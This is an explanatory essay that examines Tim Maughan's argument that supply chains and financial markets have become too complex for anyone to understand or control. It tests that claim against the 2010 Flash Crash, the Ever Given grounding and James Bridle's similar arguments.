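# Tim Maughan's essays on a world too complex to understand

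## Maughan's reporting and the OneZero column

Tim Maughan is a British novelist and journalist who writes about logistics, surveillance and other large technical systems that modern life depends on. He grew up in Bristol and now lives in Canada. For OneZero, a technology magazine on the publishing platform Medium, he wrote an essay called "The Modern World Has Finally Become Too Complex for Any of Us to Understand". He thinks automated shipping, automated trading and similar systems have become too complex for the people who are supposed to run them. The account of the essay below relies on interviews with Maughan and commentary by other writers. Before writing the essay, he had explored the subject by travelling on a container ship, visiting several Chinese factories and writing a novel.

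A supply chain is the set of linked firms, ships, ports, factories and software that turns raw materials into goods and delivers them. In Preposterous Universe's *Christopher Mims on Our Interconnected Industrial Ecology*, the podcast's host, the physicist Sean Carroll, explains that the raw materials come from one place, the factories are in another, and the buyers live somewhere else again. His example of a weak point is the Ever Given, the container ship that got stuck in the Suez Canal in 2021 and slowed trade around the world. Carroll's guest, the Wall Street Journal reporter Christopher Mims, told Michigan Public (2022) that supply chains "are really made out of people", and that without enough workers to run the automation, goods move too slowly and prices go up.

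Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of financial assets by software that decides when and what to trade. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of finance, explains in *How to Make Money in Microseconds*, published in the London Review of Books, that an "execution" algorithm is meant to avoid losing money while trading. A market-making algorithm tries to earn money by continuously quoting a price at which it will sell a company's shares and a slightly lower price at which it will buy them. If it buys at $10.00 and sells at $10.01, it keeps the cent. Human dealers have always tried to do the same thing, but the software revises its quotes far faster. MacKenzie thinks these revisions are almost certainly the main source of the flood of orders and cancellations that follows even a minor change in supply or demand. The fastest form of algorithmic trading is high-frequency trading, in which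 a program often holds a position for a second or less.

A complex system has many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to predict from the parts alone. Steve Melia, a transport researcher at UWE Bristol who draws on Maughan's work, gives the practical upshot in *Peak Complexity*: a minor change in one part of a system may have a major effect somewhere else. New York had a small demonstration on 13 July 2019. As Jeffrey Moro (2019) recounts in *Dance Apocalyptic*, an essay on Maughan's fiction, an explosion at a single substation on West 49th Street cut the power to most Broadway theatres, to traffic lights along the West Side and to several subway stations, and the trouble then spread through the transit network of all five boroughs. (People could still explain that blackout afterwards. "Hard to predict" is a weaker condition than "impossible to understand", and Maughan's title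 asserts the stronger one.)

### Three weeks up the supply chain

In 2014 Maughan mainly wrote short science fiction and had published one collection, *Paintwork* (2011). In *Infinite Detail* (2020), a Good Trouble interview about his novel, he says he "wasn't even working seriously as a journalist at that point". That year Unknown Fields, a design studio directed by Kate Davies and Liam Young, invited him to China. According to Marianna Tsionki (2022), in *Unknown Fields Division*, the studio runs expeditions to the mines, ports and industrial zones behind everyday products, and makes films and objects out of what the travellers find. It wanted a fiction writer to help with short speculative films.

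The group set out to follow consumer goods backwards. The three-week trip began with a week on a huge container ship. The group then travelled up the supply chain, through markets and factories, to the place where the raw materials come out of the ground.

Life on the ship was probably much as Dan Williams describes it in *Postcards From A Supply Chain*, a nine-part travelogue of a Maersk voyage that Unknown Fields organised the same year. This was very likely the same trip, though Williams's ports are in South Korea, China and Taiwan, while Tsionki lists Shanghai, Singapore and Busan. Williams found long stretches of calm on a rigid timetable, a bridge full of autopilot systems, and an engineering control room from which the whole ship felt like one vast machine. He gave an entire episode to the twistlock, the fitting that stops stacked containers from falling into the sea.

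A writer for Make Works, a website about manufacturing, went with Unknown Fields one August to the wholesale market at Yiwu and found a "street" of stalls selling souvenirs for every conceivable nation and city. The souvenirs are made in Chinese factories, pass through Yiwu and travel thousands of miles by sea to the places whose names they carry, where tourists buy them and, in many cases, fly them home to China. The best-known factory in Shenzhen is the Foxconn plant, which has an estimated half a million employees. Vice's *The Changing Face of Shenzhen, the World's Gadget Factory*, one of the articles Maughan selects for his own website, opens by noting that Foxconn is only one of several hundred factories in and around the city.

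The journey ended in Inner Mongolia, near the city of Baotou and the Bayan Obo mines. The mines produce rare earths, a group of 17 elements used in products such as hard drives, colour displays and batteries. Rare earths are not especially scarce, but most deposits are too thin to be worth mining. Even in richer deposits they are mixed with other elements, so refiners must separate them with repeated baths of harsh chemicals. The waste goes into an artificial lake. An article from the American Ceramic Society, which quotes Maughan's BBC report from Baotou at some length, describes pipes pouring black sludge at the lake's edge and soil with three times the background level of radiation. Maughan wrote of refinery towers, half-finished apartment blocks and a constant smell of sulphur. He also suggested that China's hold on the market may owe less to geology than to its willingness to accept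 environmental damage that other countries avoid.

The most quoted number from the trip is that refining one ton of rare earths leaves 75 tons of acidic waste water. At 100,000 tons of rare earths a year, that comes to 7.5 million tons. Tsionki and the American Ceramic Society both give the 75-ton figure, but both took it from Unknown Fields, so it is a single estimate, and it comes from a studio with a point to make. To illustrate that point, the studio brought mud back from the lake and had it made into three vases in the style of Ming porcelain. The Glass Room's *Rare Earthenware*, which presents the film of the journey, explains that the size of each vase corresponds to the waste from making one product. The studio puts that waste at 380 grams for a smartphone, 1.22 kilograms for a laptop and 2.66 kilograms for a cell of an electric car battery.

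The trip provides limited evidence about the world economy. At each stop, Maughan met people who knew their own work, but he and everyone else on the route mostly couldn't see the orders, schedules and software that connected the stops. He could report firsthand that the people he met had only a partial view. It is an inference that nobody anywhere has a fuller one, and three weeks of travel can't settle whether it is true.

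### From reporting to fiction

Back home, Maughan turned the journey into several articles for the BBC. He told Good Trouble that he had suddenly become a "real" journalist, and had even won an award. On his website, he identifies it as the 2015 Seahorse Award for Supply Chain Journalist of the Year. According to Adweek's *This Journalism Prize Is Shaped Like a Seahorse* (2015), London's Seahorse Club gives these awards to reporters who cover freight, shipping and logistics. The award is some evidence that Maughan described container shipping accurately, since a newcomer who had got it wrong would have been unlikely to win a prize in such a specialist field.

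Maughan was glad to have shown a wide audience a world that it relies on and rarely sees, but that wasn't enough for him. The harm manufacturing does to people, the "vast automated infrastructure" and the ecological damage had affected him deeply, and he couldn't express that in journalism, "with its need to appear to be factual and objective". So he wrote a couple of stories set inside factories he had visited. Only one had a speculative twist, and it was slight. Both felt "incredibly dystopian" to him, although neither departed from reality in any major way. He called the experience career-defining and decided to use science fiction "as a way of augmenting my journalism".

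This was more a return to fiction than a conversion to it, since Unknown Fields had originally hired him as a storyteller, but his material had changed. His complaint about journalism was narrow. He said the conventions of reporting kept him from conveying what it was like to stand inside a supply chain, not that reporters can't find out how supply chains work.

His working method since then starts from the question "what could possibly go wrong?", which he calls a "slightly sarcastic and tongue-in-cheek mantra" in HOLO's *The MUTEK Recorder*. For several years he reposted excited technology headlines on Twitter with the question attached. In 2020 he ran a workshop in which 30 people used articles from his collection to write speculative headlines, with outcomes ranging from banal to horrific. HOLO connects the habit to a remark by the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl, that a good story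 should predict the traffic jam and not the automobile. The method is a productive way to find failures that enthusiasts have overlooked, but it is one-sided by design, because participants don't have to ask what might go right or who might notice and repair the fault.

### "Infinite Detail" as a thought experiment

Maughan's novel *Infinite Detail*, which came out of this work, was published in March 2019. According to its publisher, MCD Books, it is about a world where an act of anonymous cyberterrorism has permanently switched off the internet, and global trade, travel and communication have collapsed. The chapters alternate between "Before" and "After". In the "Before" chapters, Rushdi Mannan, a hacker who helped to found a surveillance-free zone in the Stokes Croft district of Bristol, travels to New York to meet his boyfriend. In the "After" chapters, set ten years later, the people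 of Stokes Croft live among the remains and trade cassettes and old trainers as valuables.

The book works much like a philosopher's thought experiment, which removes one factor and holds the rest fixed. Everything in "Before" is close to the real world of the late 2010s. Maughan then takes away the network and follows the consequences. Boing Boing (2019) lists collapsed supply chains, plagues, civil unrest, starvation and revolutions. The review in Strange Horizons specifies shortages of medicine, food and any spare part that people used to print or order. Bicycles, some trains and a little solar power survive. The reader learns which parts of ordinary life depended on the network, and few people would think of most of them as "online". Paul Graham Raven (2021), in *Infinite Detail by Tim Maughan*, treats this as central to the book, in which "the internet" means the systems "that feed us,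 light us, keep us warm and connected". Raven, who discloses that he is a friend of Maughan's, finds nothing in the book implausible.

The novel is about ignorance as much as dependence, and it shows ignorance at every level. Frank, at the bottom, collects cans in New York for the deposit money. Somebody has put radio tags on the cans, and he can no longer return them because he can't prove that he bought them. When Mannan resets the tags with a handheld device, Frank doesn't understand what he is seeing and thinks Mannan is crazy. Maughan told Annalee Newitz, in *"Infinite Detail" Imagines an Apocalypse Many of Us Long For*, that "the crux of the book" is that a technology can upend the lives of people who have never heard of it and then leave them behind. A trader at a Manhattan party, near the top, tells Mannan that the banks, the investors and the programmers each know only their own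 little bit of the market. "Market basically runs itself", he says. "Just nobody knows how anymore." Even the attackers may not have understood their weapon, which one character guesses they had found or stolen.

Maughan told Publishers Weekly that revolution might be the right answer to an all-powerful technological state, but that it needs some model of what happens afterward. He compared revolution without one to Brexit, where people did not know basic things such as how trade would fare or where the food would come from. He was just as doubtful about individuals quietly withdrawing, because Uber drivers, journalists and music producers can't simply quit the platforms they work through.

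If the author has his facts right, as reviewers who know the subject think Maughan does, a novel like this can show what depends on what, but not how likely a collapse is. Maughan stipulates that the attack is total and permanent, and the collapse in the book depends almost entirely on those two assumptions. The substation fire in Manhattan was local, and engineers restored the power the same night. A network that fails in pieces, with people at hand to repair it, is much less frightening than one that vanishes, and the book gives no reason to expect a network to vanish.

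### When the column began

Maughan gave the idea that nobody understands the markets to a fictional trader in *Infinite Detail* before he argued for it in his own voice in the OneZero essay. The novel came out in March 2019. The column was still new on 23 December 2020, when the critic Paris Marx released an interview with Maughan on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. According to the notes for the episode, *The Complex Systems that Govern Our Lives w/ Tim Maughan* (2020), he "is writing a new column for OneZero".

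The column was called "No One's Driving". The podcast notes link to its "first article" without giving a title. This was very probably "The Modern World Has Finally Become Too Complex for Any of Us to Understand", the only OneZero piece among the selected works on Maughan's website. The word "first" suggests that he planned more, and the website's list may leave some out, but neither source names a second instalment. Some years later, Melia recommended Maughan's "articles", in the plural, but linked only to that essay.

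## The argument that nobody understands or controls these systems

Melia, who gives the fullest account of Maughan's argument, reports that people who work in a supply chain can't see or understand the systems that control their work. Algorithms direct everyone from factory workers to ships' captains. Whatever makes the system work also makes it vulnerable, and harder to fix when it breaks. Maughan draws an analogy with government, arguing that voters no longer elect leaders but "middle managers" who can't really change very much. The conclusion is stronger in the notes to his interview with Tech Won't Save Us, where complex technological systems "rob us of our power to control our collective destiny".

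### What people inside a supply chain can see

The claim that everyone has only a partial view holds up well. In *Breakpoints and Black Boxes*, a study of supply-chain software, Miriam Posner goes further than Maughan could from his journey, finding that in most cases nobody knows what a whole supply chain looks like, "least of all the companies whose labels are on the box". A workshop that makes one component only has to know its immediate suppliers and customers. If it closes, those firms find a replacement, and firms further along the chain may never hear about it. After the 2011 tsunami, one Japanese company needed years to map its suppliers.

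People inside a single company also see only part of the process. In SAP, the most widely used software of this kind, one specialist forecasts demand by the month, another turns the forecast into a production plan by the week, and a third breaks the plan into shifts and batches, in intervals as short as one second. Each hands over a result without the data behind it, so the person who schedules the factory can't check the reasoning behind the production plan.

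The claim about algorithms is shakier, at least at sea. Data & Society's *The hidden network that keeps the world running*, the announcement for a talk by Maughan, refers to a "semi-autonomous infrastructure" that algorithms help to manage, which implies that people still manage part of it. Dan Williams describes the ship's bridge in *The Ship's Cockpit*, an episode of his travelogue for How We Get To Next. The autopilot handles the long straight stretches and people steer the ship into port. When a faulty sensor led to an engine shutdown one night, the crew calmly took the helm, steered out of the shipping lane and had the engine running again within minutes. The captain was more bothered that the email had gone down, because the ship got its instructions from the operations office that way. The captain does follow someone else's plan, but captains took orders from head office long before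 there was software, and an emailed order could come from a person or a program.

In strategy+business' *Logistical feats*, Christopher Mims thinks the answer differs at every step of the chain. He separates jobs "above" the API, an interface through which one piece of software gives instructions to another, from jobs "below" it. A harbour pilot has rare skills and is above it. A driver for a subcontracted delivery company is below it, and an algorithm directs the driver's work. Much of the system isn't automated. According to Posner's *Ghost Ships* (2022), shippers sent only 1.2 percent of bills of lading, the documents that prove who owns a cargo, digitally in 2021. During the pandemic, some containers sat in port because the paperwork to release them couldn't travel by air.

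Just-in-time production shows clearly how efficiency can lead to fragility. A company keeps as little stock as it can and relies on quick deliveries. This saves money and works well when one supplier fails, since another can step in. In early 2020, suppliers failed everywhere at once, and there was nobody to step in. Posner explains that companies could have looked for weak points beforehand and arranged spare capacity, but gathering that information would have slowed down the system they depended on. Maughan's claim that such systems are hard to repair is less well supported. Although nobody had a plan of the whole supply chain, Posner finds that it largely repaired itself in 2020, mostly because of China's pandemic response, with some trouble continuing into late 2021.

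### Understanding versus control

"Nobody understands or controls these systems" can mean that no individual understands a whole system, that no group of people could understand it, or that nobody can control it, and each claim needs different evidence.

No individual understands the whole of these systems, but that is not very alarming, because it has been true for more than a century. Works in Progress' *Magical systems thinking* (2025) traces the electric grid back to a few lamps and a water wheel in Godalming, England, in 1881. Thousands of people extended such systems over decades, and no one ever mapped out the finished product.

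Whether a group could understand the whole system depends on why it is hard to understand. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of complexity. In a system with "epistemic" complexity, the parts and their relationships are fairly stable and people could work them out in principle, but there are too many of them. More staff and better tools help. In a system with "inherent" complexity, the relationships keep changing as people use the system, so people can't predict what it will do by studying the parts beforehand. Supply chains have both kinds. A patient company can find out roughly who its suppliers are, but some will have changed by the time it finishes, and it can't predict from the list what will happen if a particular port closes next month.

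Controlling a system does not always require understanding it. The economist Brad DeLong (2024) treats control as a result of understanding when he asks how humanity can "improve our understanding, and thus our control" of the mechanisms it has built. But someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees controls the temperature of a room without knowing how the boiler works, where the draughts come in or what the weather will be tomorrow. The thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. This works because the temperature is easy to measure, the boiler reliably changes it, and the room cools slowly enough for the correction to arrive in time. When one of those conditions fails, not knowing how the boiler works starts to matter.

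People can also understand a problem and still fail to control it. In 1958 Jay Forrester described what supply-chain managers now call the bullwhip effect. When a shop runs low on a product, its manager orders a few more cases than the shop needs, the regional warehouse adds a margin of its own, and the factory ends up making far more than customers want to buy. Managers have known about this for over sixty years and still buy forecasting software to contain it.

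### The Flash Crash

Financial markets are a harder test than supply chains because problems have to be corrected in seconds. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by more than 600 points in about ten minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Sommerville and colleagues put the loss at around $800 billion. Some blue-chip shares that had cost tens of dollars sold for one cent, and others sold for about $100,000. The market recovered most of the loss over the next few minutes.

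Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), spent five months on an inquiry. They identified the trigger as a single sale by a fund-management company, of futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. (These contracts were in effect bets on the level of the S&P 500 share index.) The sequence in their report runs roughly as follows:

- At 2:32 pm the company's execution algorithm started to sell. Its target was 9 percent of the trading volume of the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.
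- High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and then quickly sold them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster, although there were few real buyers.
- At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.
- Meanwhile many firms had withdrawn from trading in individual shares. In some cases the only offers left were "stub quotes", placeholder prices such as one cent or $100,000 at which nobody had expected to trade.
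- By about 3 pm most shares were back near sensible prices. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the strangest trades.

Sommerville and colleagues stress that no software bug caused the crash. The programs belonged to rival firms, each of which kept its information to itself and could change its program without telling the others. The programs' interaction created conditions that none of the owners or developers had foreseen, and no indicator had suggested beforehand that the market was becoming unstable. The researchers call such an arrangement a "coalition of systems". Nobody can ensure that a coalition is dependable, because it isn't designed as a whole.

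This is about as good a case for Maughan's argument as exists. Every program had an owner who knew what it was for, yet the market did something that nobody wanted or expected. Regulators could largely explain the crash within five months, but their report left out Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. In 2015 US prosecutors charged him with market manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash.

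The five-second pause counts against the claim that nobody can control the market, because it worked even though nobody knew what had gone wrong. Prices are easy to read, and an exchange can reliably stop trading. People lacked time, and the pause gave them a little more of it.

The safeguards that followed mostly extended the same idea. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute pauses for large individual shares whose price moved by 10 percent or more within five minutes, and later that year it banned stub quotes. From 2013 the "limit up-limit down" rule blocked trades too far from a share's recent average price. Regulators also tightened the thresholds for halting the entire US stock market, which was halted four times in March 2020. Regulators can use these safeguards without a theory of how the algorithms interact. But the safeguards also became part of the coalition and caused problems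 of their own. On 24 August 2015 the new rules produced more than 1,200 halts, some of which made it harder for traders to value investment funds, because shares held by the funds had also stopped trading.

### The Ever Given

The cause of the most famous shipping failure of recent years, the grounding of the Ever Given in the Suez Canal, is well understood. In *Big Ship Stuck*, Georgina Voss (2024) describes how strong seasonal winds were pushing the ship towards the east bank on the morning of 23 March 2021. It was already going too fast for its size, in an attempt to push through the wind. At about 7:39 am it corrected its course too sharply, swung round and drove its bow into the sand.

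The ship had little room to spare in the canal. The University of Birmingham's *Suez Canal* gives the ship's width as 59 metres and the canal's width at the bottom as 121 metres. The ship was also 400 metres long, more than three times the canal's width at the bottom, so it didn't have to turn far to touch the side.

When the Ever Given ran aground in the Suez Canal, the effects were much larger than the cause. About 12 percent of global trade passes through the canal (Stevenson, 2021, *Professor John Carlton comments on the grounding of the Ever Given*), and the ship blocked it for six days (Dunn, 2021, *E is for Ever Given*). While the ship was still stuck, *Ship Happens*, a commentary from Liverpool John Moores University, reported that more than 300 vessels were delayed. The Ever Given alone was carrying 18,300 containers (*Top three take away lessons from the Suez Canal blockage*, The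 Conversation).

Jacobin's *The Boat Stuck in the Suez Canal Shut Down Global Commerce* calls the cause "incongruously simple", which makes the blockage weak evidence for Maughan's claim that nobody understands these systems. It does support his claim that they are fragile, but anyone with a map could see that a great deal of trade went through one narrow channel. The marine engineer John Carlton suggested that a second canal might prevent a repeat, and building one would depend on money. The people who freed the ship had to understand sand, tides and a very heavy hull, but they didn't need to know where the containers were going.

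Nobody could work out in advance who would be short of what, and when. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Blockage of the Suez Canal, March 2021* reports that 27 ships gave up waiting and went round the Cape of Good Hope. Their operators had to choose without knowing when the canal would reopen, and the ships were due at their destinations at roughly the same time as if they had stayed.

According to the same page, the Ever Given sailed under the flag of Panama. A subsidiary of a Japanese shipbuilder owned it, the Evergreen line operated it, a German company was its technical manager, and two insurers shared the risks. Dividing the roles this way makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Egypt dealt with this by impounding the ship on 13 April, and by late June the owners had reached an agreement in principle on compensation.

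### Kroll's case that inscrutability is a fallacy

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) rejects the idea that some software is beyond understanding. People build software for a purpose, and whoever puts it to use has decided that it is good enough for that purpose. They can therefore explain what it is for, why they chose its design over others and what tests it passed. Outsiders can also learn important things about software by studying its results, without following its calculations. Kroll's example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used in American bail decisions, which the news organisation ProPublica audited. The audit found that the program's wrong predictions of rearrest were nearly twice as common for black arrestees as for white arrestees.

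Kroll also denies that complexity is an excuse. Aircraft contain very complex systems, yet their makers still give robust guarantees of safety. Kroll calls it "malpractice" for a company to use software that it can't vouch for. On this view, Maughan's factory manager can't explain the production plan because an employer has decided who gets to know what.

This argument is persuasive for any system with somebody in charge of it, but nobody deployed the US stock market. On 6 May 2010 the fund company's algorithm sold what its users had instructed it to sell, at the rate they had chosen, and someone could have reviewed the design of every other program running that day without finding a cause of the crash in any of them. Kroll's test is whether a system is fit for its purpose, but in the coalitions that Sommerville and colleagues describe, each member has its own purpose and some members are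 hostile to each other.

Kroll could reply with his argument that people can review, manage and constrain a system even when they can't foresee how it will interact with the world. People design a market's rules, even though nobody designs the market itself. Sommerville and colleagues similarly say that people can design the protocols through which a coalition's members deal with one another. The ban on stub quotes was a change to rules of this kind. Kroll's argument therefore still holds for the parts of a system and the rules that connect them. It gives much less reason to expect that anyone will foresee the next crash, since nobody may yet have thought of the rules that would prevent it.

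### Secrecy as a rival explanation

Perhaps people don't understand supply chains because other people won't tell them. Shipping offers quite good evidence for this. As Posner explains, anyone with an internet connection can watch large ships move around the world, because international rules require them to broadcast their positions. But information about their cargo sits in the separate databases of shipping companies and customs agencies. Competing business interests, incompatible formats and differing laws keep these databases apart. Some carriers don't want to share data that a rival could use.

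Someone with the power to combine the records can get a fuller picture. The Chinese government sponsors a platform, Logink, that collects cargo manifests, bills of lading and customs documents from participating ports in Asia and Europe and combines them with ship positions and historical trends. Logink covers only some ports, but it is evidence against the idea that the information is beyond human reach.

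Ignorance can also be convenient. In 2015 the Associated Press reported that Burmese migrants were working as slaves on shrimp boats off Thailand. Although reporters had been able to uncover this, a sourcing executive at a seafood company answered, Posner recounts, that "the supply chain is quite cloudy, especially when it comes from offshore". He added that everybody was aware such things were possible.

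Posner herself gives the best reply to the secrecy explanation. She agrees that the gaps in knowledge are strategic, but thinks a person who could see an entire supply network would probably find it too complex to understand. The gaps also help the network function, because thousands of firms can change suppliers quickly without reporting to a centre. If every company opened its databases, outsiders still couldn't predict how the whole network would behave, but they could answer many particular questions, such as which boats caught a given batch of shrimp. Those are the questions that matter for most of the harms Maughan saw on his journey.

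### Politicians as middle managers

The evidence supports the political conclusion least. A ship's captain can't change the schedule because somebody else sets it, but governments often set the rules themselves. In the two cases above, they used that power. American regulators rewrote the rules of trading, and Egypt held a ship until its owners agreed to terms.

Maughan's point is stronger if it rests more on borders than on complexity. The United Nations published standards for digital trade documents in 2015, but Posner finds no organisation powerful enough to impose them on the entire shipping industry. In March 2022, the Biden administration took up the problem by launching an advisory group to develop a "proof-of-concept information exchange". That sounds like a middle manager's work, but the officials involved understood the problem well enough. They lacked authority over the foreign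 carriers, ports and legislatures that would all have had to agree.

Organisations can also create a lack of control. In the Salon interview *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), the economist Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks", arrangements that produce decisions with no identifiable human owner. SAP's chain of planners can work this way. A supervisor can defend harsh shifts by pointing to someone else's plan, while the forecaster can fairly claim to have predicted only demand. Davies set out to write a book about how terrible this was, but about a year in he concluded that a modern industrial society can't run if individuals have to make every decision and answer for it personally, so some of these arrangements have to exist. Voters can still ask which ones are necessary and who benefits from them.

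Maughan doesn't seem to believe that people are helpless either. He told Good Trouble that he admired an essay by the writer Astra Taylor, who distinguishes activism, which is often brief, from organising, which is slow, local and takes up a large part of someone's life. As he relays it, Taylor's view is that political change comes from organising. Jacobin draws a similar lesson from the Ever Given, arguing that if one ship could stop that much commerce, organised workers could too. Dockworkers can close a port without understanding the whole supply chain, but they would need to know a good deal more about it to run the port differently afterwards, which is also Maughan's worry about revolutions.

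## James Bridle's "New Dark Age" and similar arguments

Like Maughan, James Bridle thinks people no longer understand or control the systems they built. Bridle, a British artist and writer with a background in computer science, made a broader version of the argument in *New Dark Age* (2018), which came out nine months before Maughan's *Infinite Detail*. Their ideas are similar, but there is no documented influence between them.

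Bridle argues against the Enlightenment belief that more information leads to better decisions. In a passage Powell quotes in *James Bridle, 'New Dark Age'*, Bridle writes that technology has transformed the planet and its societies over the last century but "has failed to transform our understanding of these things". Another passage, in Kirkus Reviews' *New Dark Age*, adds that even as people's knowledge of the world grows, they are "less and less able to do anything about it".

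Those are separate claims, and The Intercept (2018) reports an example of each. Intelligence agencies tried to "collect it all", but in 2013 a US presidential commission judged mass surveillance "not essential to preventing attacks". The agencies had more information but not much more understanding. That year Edward Snowden revealed in detail how the surveillance worked, and Bridle thinks this changed very little. (Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, so this example is weaker than Bridle makes it.) Bridle's explanation is that people confuse "throwing light upon the subject" with thinking about it, and thinking about it with having power over it.

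### Computational thinking

Bridle calls the underlying mistake "computational thinking". (Computer science teachers use the phrase differently, for the skill of breaking a problem into steps a computer could carry out.) In Google Design's *Design Notes Episode 17* (2018), a podcast interview, Bridle starts from "solutionism", the view that the world's troubles are technical problems with one right answer, which more technology will find. Solutionism becomes computational thinking when people no longer notice that they hold it. They treat the world as something to calculate and assume that everything would become clear if somebody could gather all the data.

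Bridle's favourite counterexample comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, the meteorologist who worked out how to calculate the weather. Richardson was also a pacifist, and he wondered whether countries with a longer shared border were more likely to go to war. He couldn't settle how long a border was, because a shorter ruler follows more of the bends and gives a greater length. Bridle concludes that it is "complexity all the way down".

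That goes too far, because the length grows in a regular way, roughly as $L = k\,r^{1-D}$, where $r$ is the length of the ruler and $k$ and $D$ are constants for a particular coast. For the west coast of Britain, $D$ is about 1.25, so halving the ruler increases the measured length by about 19 percent. The coast has no single true length, but it has a definite length for a given ruler, and we can predict the length that a different ruler would give.

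The book's argument about weather forecasts has a similar problem. As The Intercept summarises it, forecasting assumes that the future will resemble the past, climate change makes that less true, and the computers that make the forecasts add to climate change. But conventional forecasts apply the laws of physics to today's measurements. Those laws still hold in a warmer climate, and forecasts have improved through decades of warming. Bridle's argument is stronger for software that learns from people's past choices, because it can learn their prejudices too.

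Teaching everyone to code wouldn't end computational thinking, because programmers can hold the same assumptions as anyone else. In a passage quoted in Resilience's *Beyond Computational Thinking* (2019), Bridle points out that learning to plumb a sink doesn't teach anyone about water tables, ageing infrastructure or social policy. People need "systemic literacy", which Burlington Contemporary explains as knowing the reasoning behind a system's design and being able to change the conditions it works under.

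People need only a rough working model of the software they rely on, but most don't have one. Bridle told Google Design that they would be terrible at fixing the plumbing, but know roughly what it should do, what the danger signs are and how to describe a fault to someone who can repair it. This modest standard is a little hard to reconcile with the book's gloom. In the same interview, Bridle says that machine learning was "fiendishly complicated" at first but that anyone with enough time and some online tutorials can understand it. The "basically unknowable" part is how many such systems interact in the world, which is close to what Sommerville and colleagues call inherent complexity.

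### Children's videos on YouTube

Bridle published a version of one chapter as an essay, *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (2017). It is about the videos small children watch on YouTube and shows how Bridle thinks a system can do harm that hardly anyone intends.

People who make these videos earn money from advertisements, so they want their work to appear in search results, the sidebar and the autoplay queue. When one kind of video becomes popular, other producers copy it and fill their titles with every related keyword. By 2017 there were at least 17 million versions of a nursery rhyme called "Finger Family". Bounce Patrol Kids, a professional channel with human actors and almost two million subscribers, put out about one video a week, working through combinations such as Finger Family with farm animals and Finger Family with Batman. Other channels used no actors and recombined stock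 animations, soundtracks and keywords. Bots watched and commented on many of the videos, so the viewing figures are unreliable, but many real children were watching too.

Bridle examines one video whose title begins "Wrong Heads Disney Wrong Ears" and also includes "Learn Colors" and "Finger Family". Heads from Disney's *Aladdin* drift over the wrong bodies. A little girl from a different film cries when a head doesn't match the body and cheers when it does. The video is harmless and very odd. The channel that made it had only 170 subscribers, but there were thousands of channels like it. In other videos, the cartoon character Peppa Pig drinks bleach, or goes to a dentist who more or less tortures her. Some of these videos are obviously parodies. The dentist one begins like a parody and then turns into the usual automated repetition, and Bridle can't tell who or what made it.

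Bridle thinks "the scale and logic of the system is complicit" in all this, while newspapers treated it as a failure of YouTube's filters. Producers make what ranks well, and the ranking depends partly on what gets watched, including videos that toddlers open by prodding at the sidebar.

The essay is more convincing about incentives than about automation. Bridle says the title alone confirms that the "Wrong Heads" video had an automated origin, but a bored person pasting in popular keywords would have produced the same title. The case is also a weaker example of lost control than the Flash Crash, because a single company owned the platform and its ranking software. Later that month YouTube deleted Toy Freaks, its 68th most popular channel, where a father had shown his two daughters vomiting and in pain. Although YouTube couldn't check every upload, the deletion showed that it could do more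 than it had been doing.

### How Bridle and Maughan differ

The ship's captain and the factory worker in Maughan's account can't see the orders and software that connect them. A big enough database might, in principle, make those connections visible. Bridle would not expect it to help much because, in Bridle's view, the urge to collect everything is part of the problem. Bridle's account is closest to Maughan's in its description of Amazon's warehouse at Rugeley in England, which Neal Harris (2019) relays in a review also titled *New Dark Age*. A computer decides where to put each item, so a novel may end up beside knitting needles or cuddly toys. Workers can't find anything without a handheld device that tells them where to go and tracks their pace. They are in much the same position as Maughan's factory workers, except that somebody at Amazon chose this arrangement and presumably understands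 the reasons for it.

Bridle says much more about who gains. Harris quotes the book on "an ever-increasing opacity allied to a concentration of power", where opacity means that people can't see or follow how a system works. The book's example is Hillingdon Hospital in west London, where inspectors had raised concerns about staff shortages and ageing buildings. A company called Decyben SAS had microwave transmitters on the hospital's roof, carrying data from the London Stock Exchange. Microwaves travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light does through glass fibre, and high-frequency traders will pay for that advantage. Decyben was a front for another company. The public couldn't judge whether the rent was generous, because the terms of the deal were secret rather than too complex to understand.

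Melia names no comparable winners in his summary of Maughan. In his reporting from Baotou, Maughan makes clear who suffers, but he portrays politicians as only middle managers, and the Manhattan trader in his novel is rich and as baffled as everyone else.

Bridle asks for "new metaphors" before new technology, and for "cloudy thinking", which accepts that some things can't be known and acts on provisional knowledge anyway. The risk is that accepting uncertainty can be convenient, as it was for the seafood executive who called his supply chain "quite cloudy". ArtReview (2018) finds that Bridle reaches an "old-fashioned conclusion", that people should share knowledge and build coalitions. This is similar to the slow political organising that Maughan admires.

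### Arbesman, Auerbach and Tainter

The Quietus remarks in *Cloud Cuckoo Land*, its review of Bridle, that each year seems to bring a new pile of books warning about surveillance and automation. The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman reaches a similar diagnosis to Bridle's in *Overcomplicated* (2016), but he is calmer and much more hopeful. In his account, technology outgrows understanding for ordinary reasons. Engineers build on old parts instead of replacing them, connect things that used to be separate, and write special rules for rare cases. Arbesman recommends humility toward the result, without fear or worship. He wants people to study technology more as a field biologist studies wildlife, collecting odd specimens, such as software bugs, and learning a little from each, and less as a physicist looks for one elegant theory.

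David Auerbach, a former software engineer at Microsoft and Google, worries in *Meganets* (2023) about huge networks, such as Facebook, in which the users and the software constantly change each other's behaviour. The company owns the machines and writes the code but can't control the outcome in detail, because the network has changed by the time anyone works out what it was doing. Auerbach thinks people can still influence such a network with blunt measures, such as slowing the spread of everything instead of hunting for each bad post. This claim is more careful than "nobody controls these systems", and it fits the evidence better.

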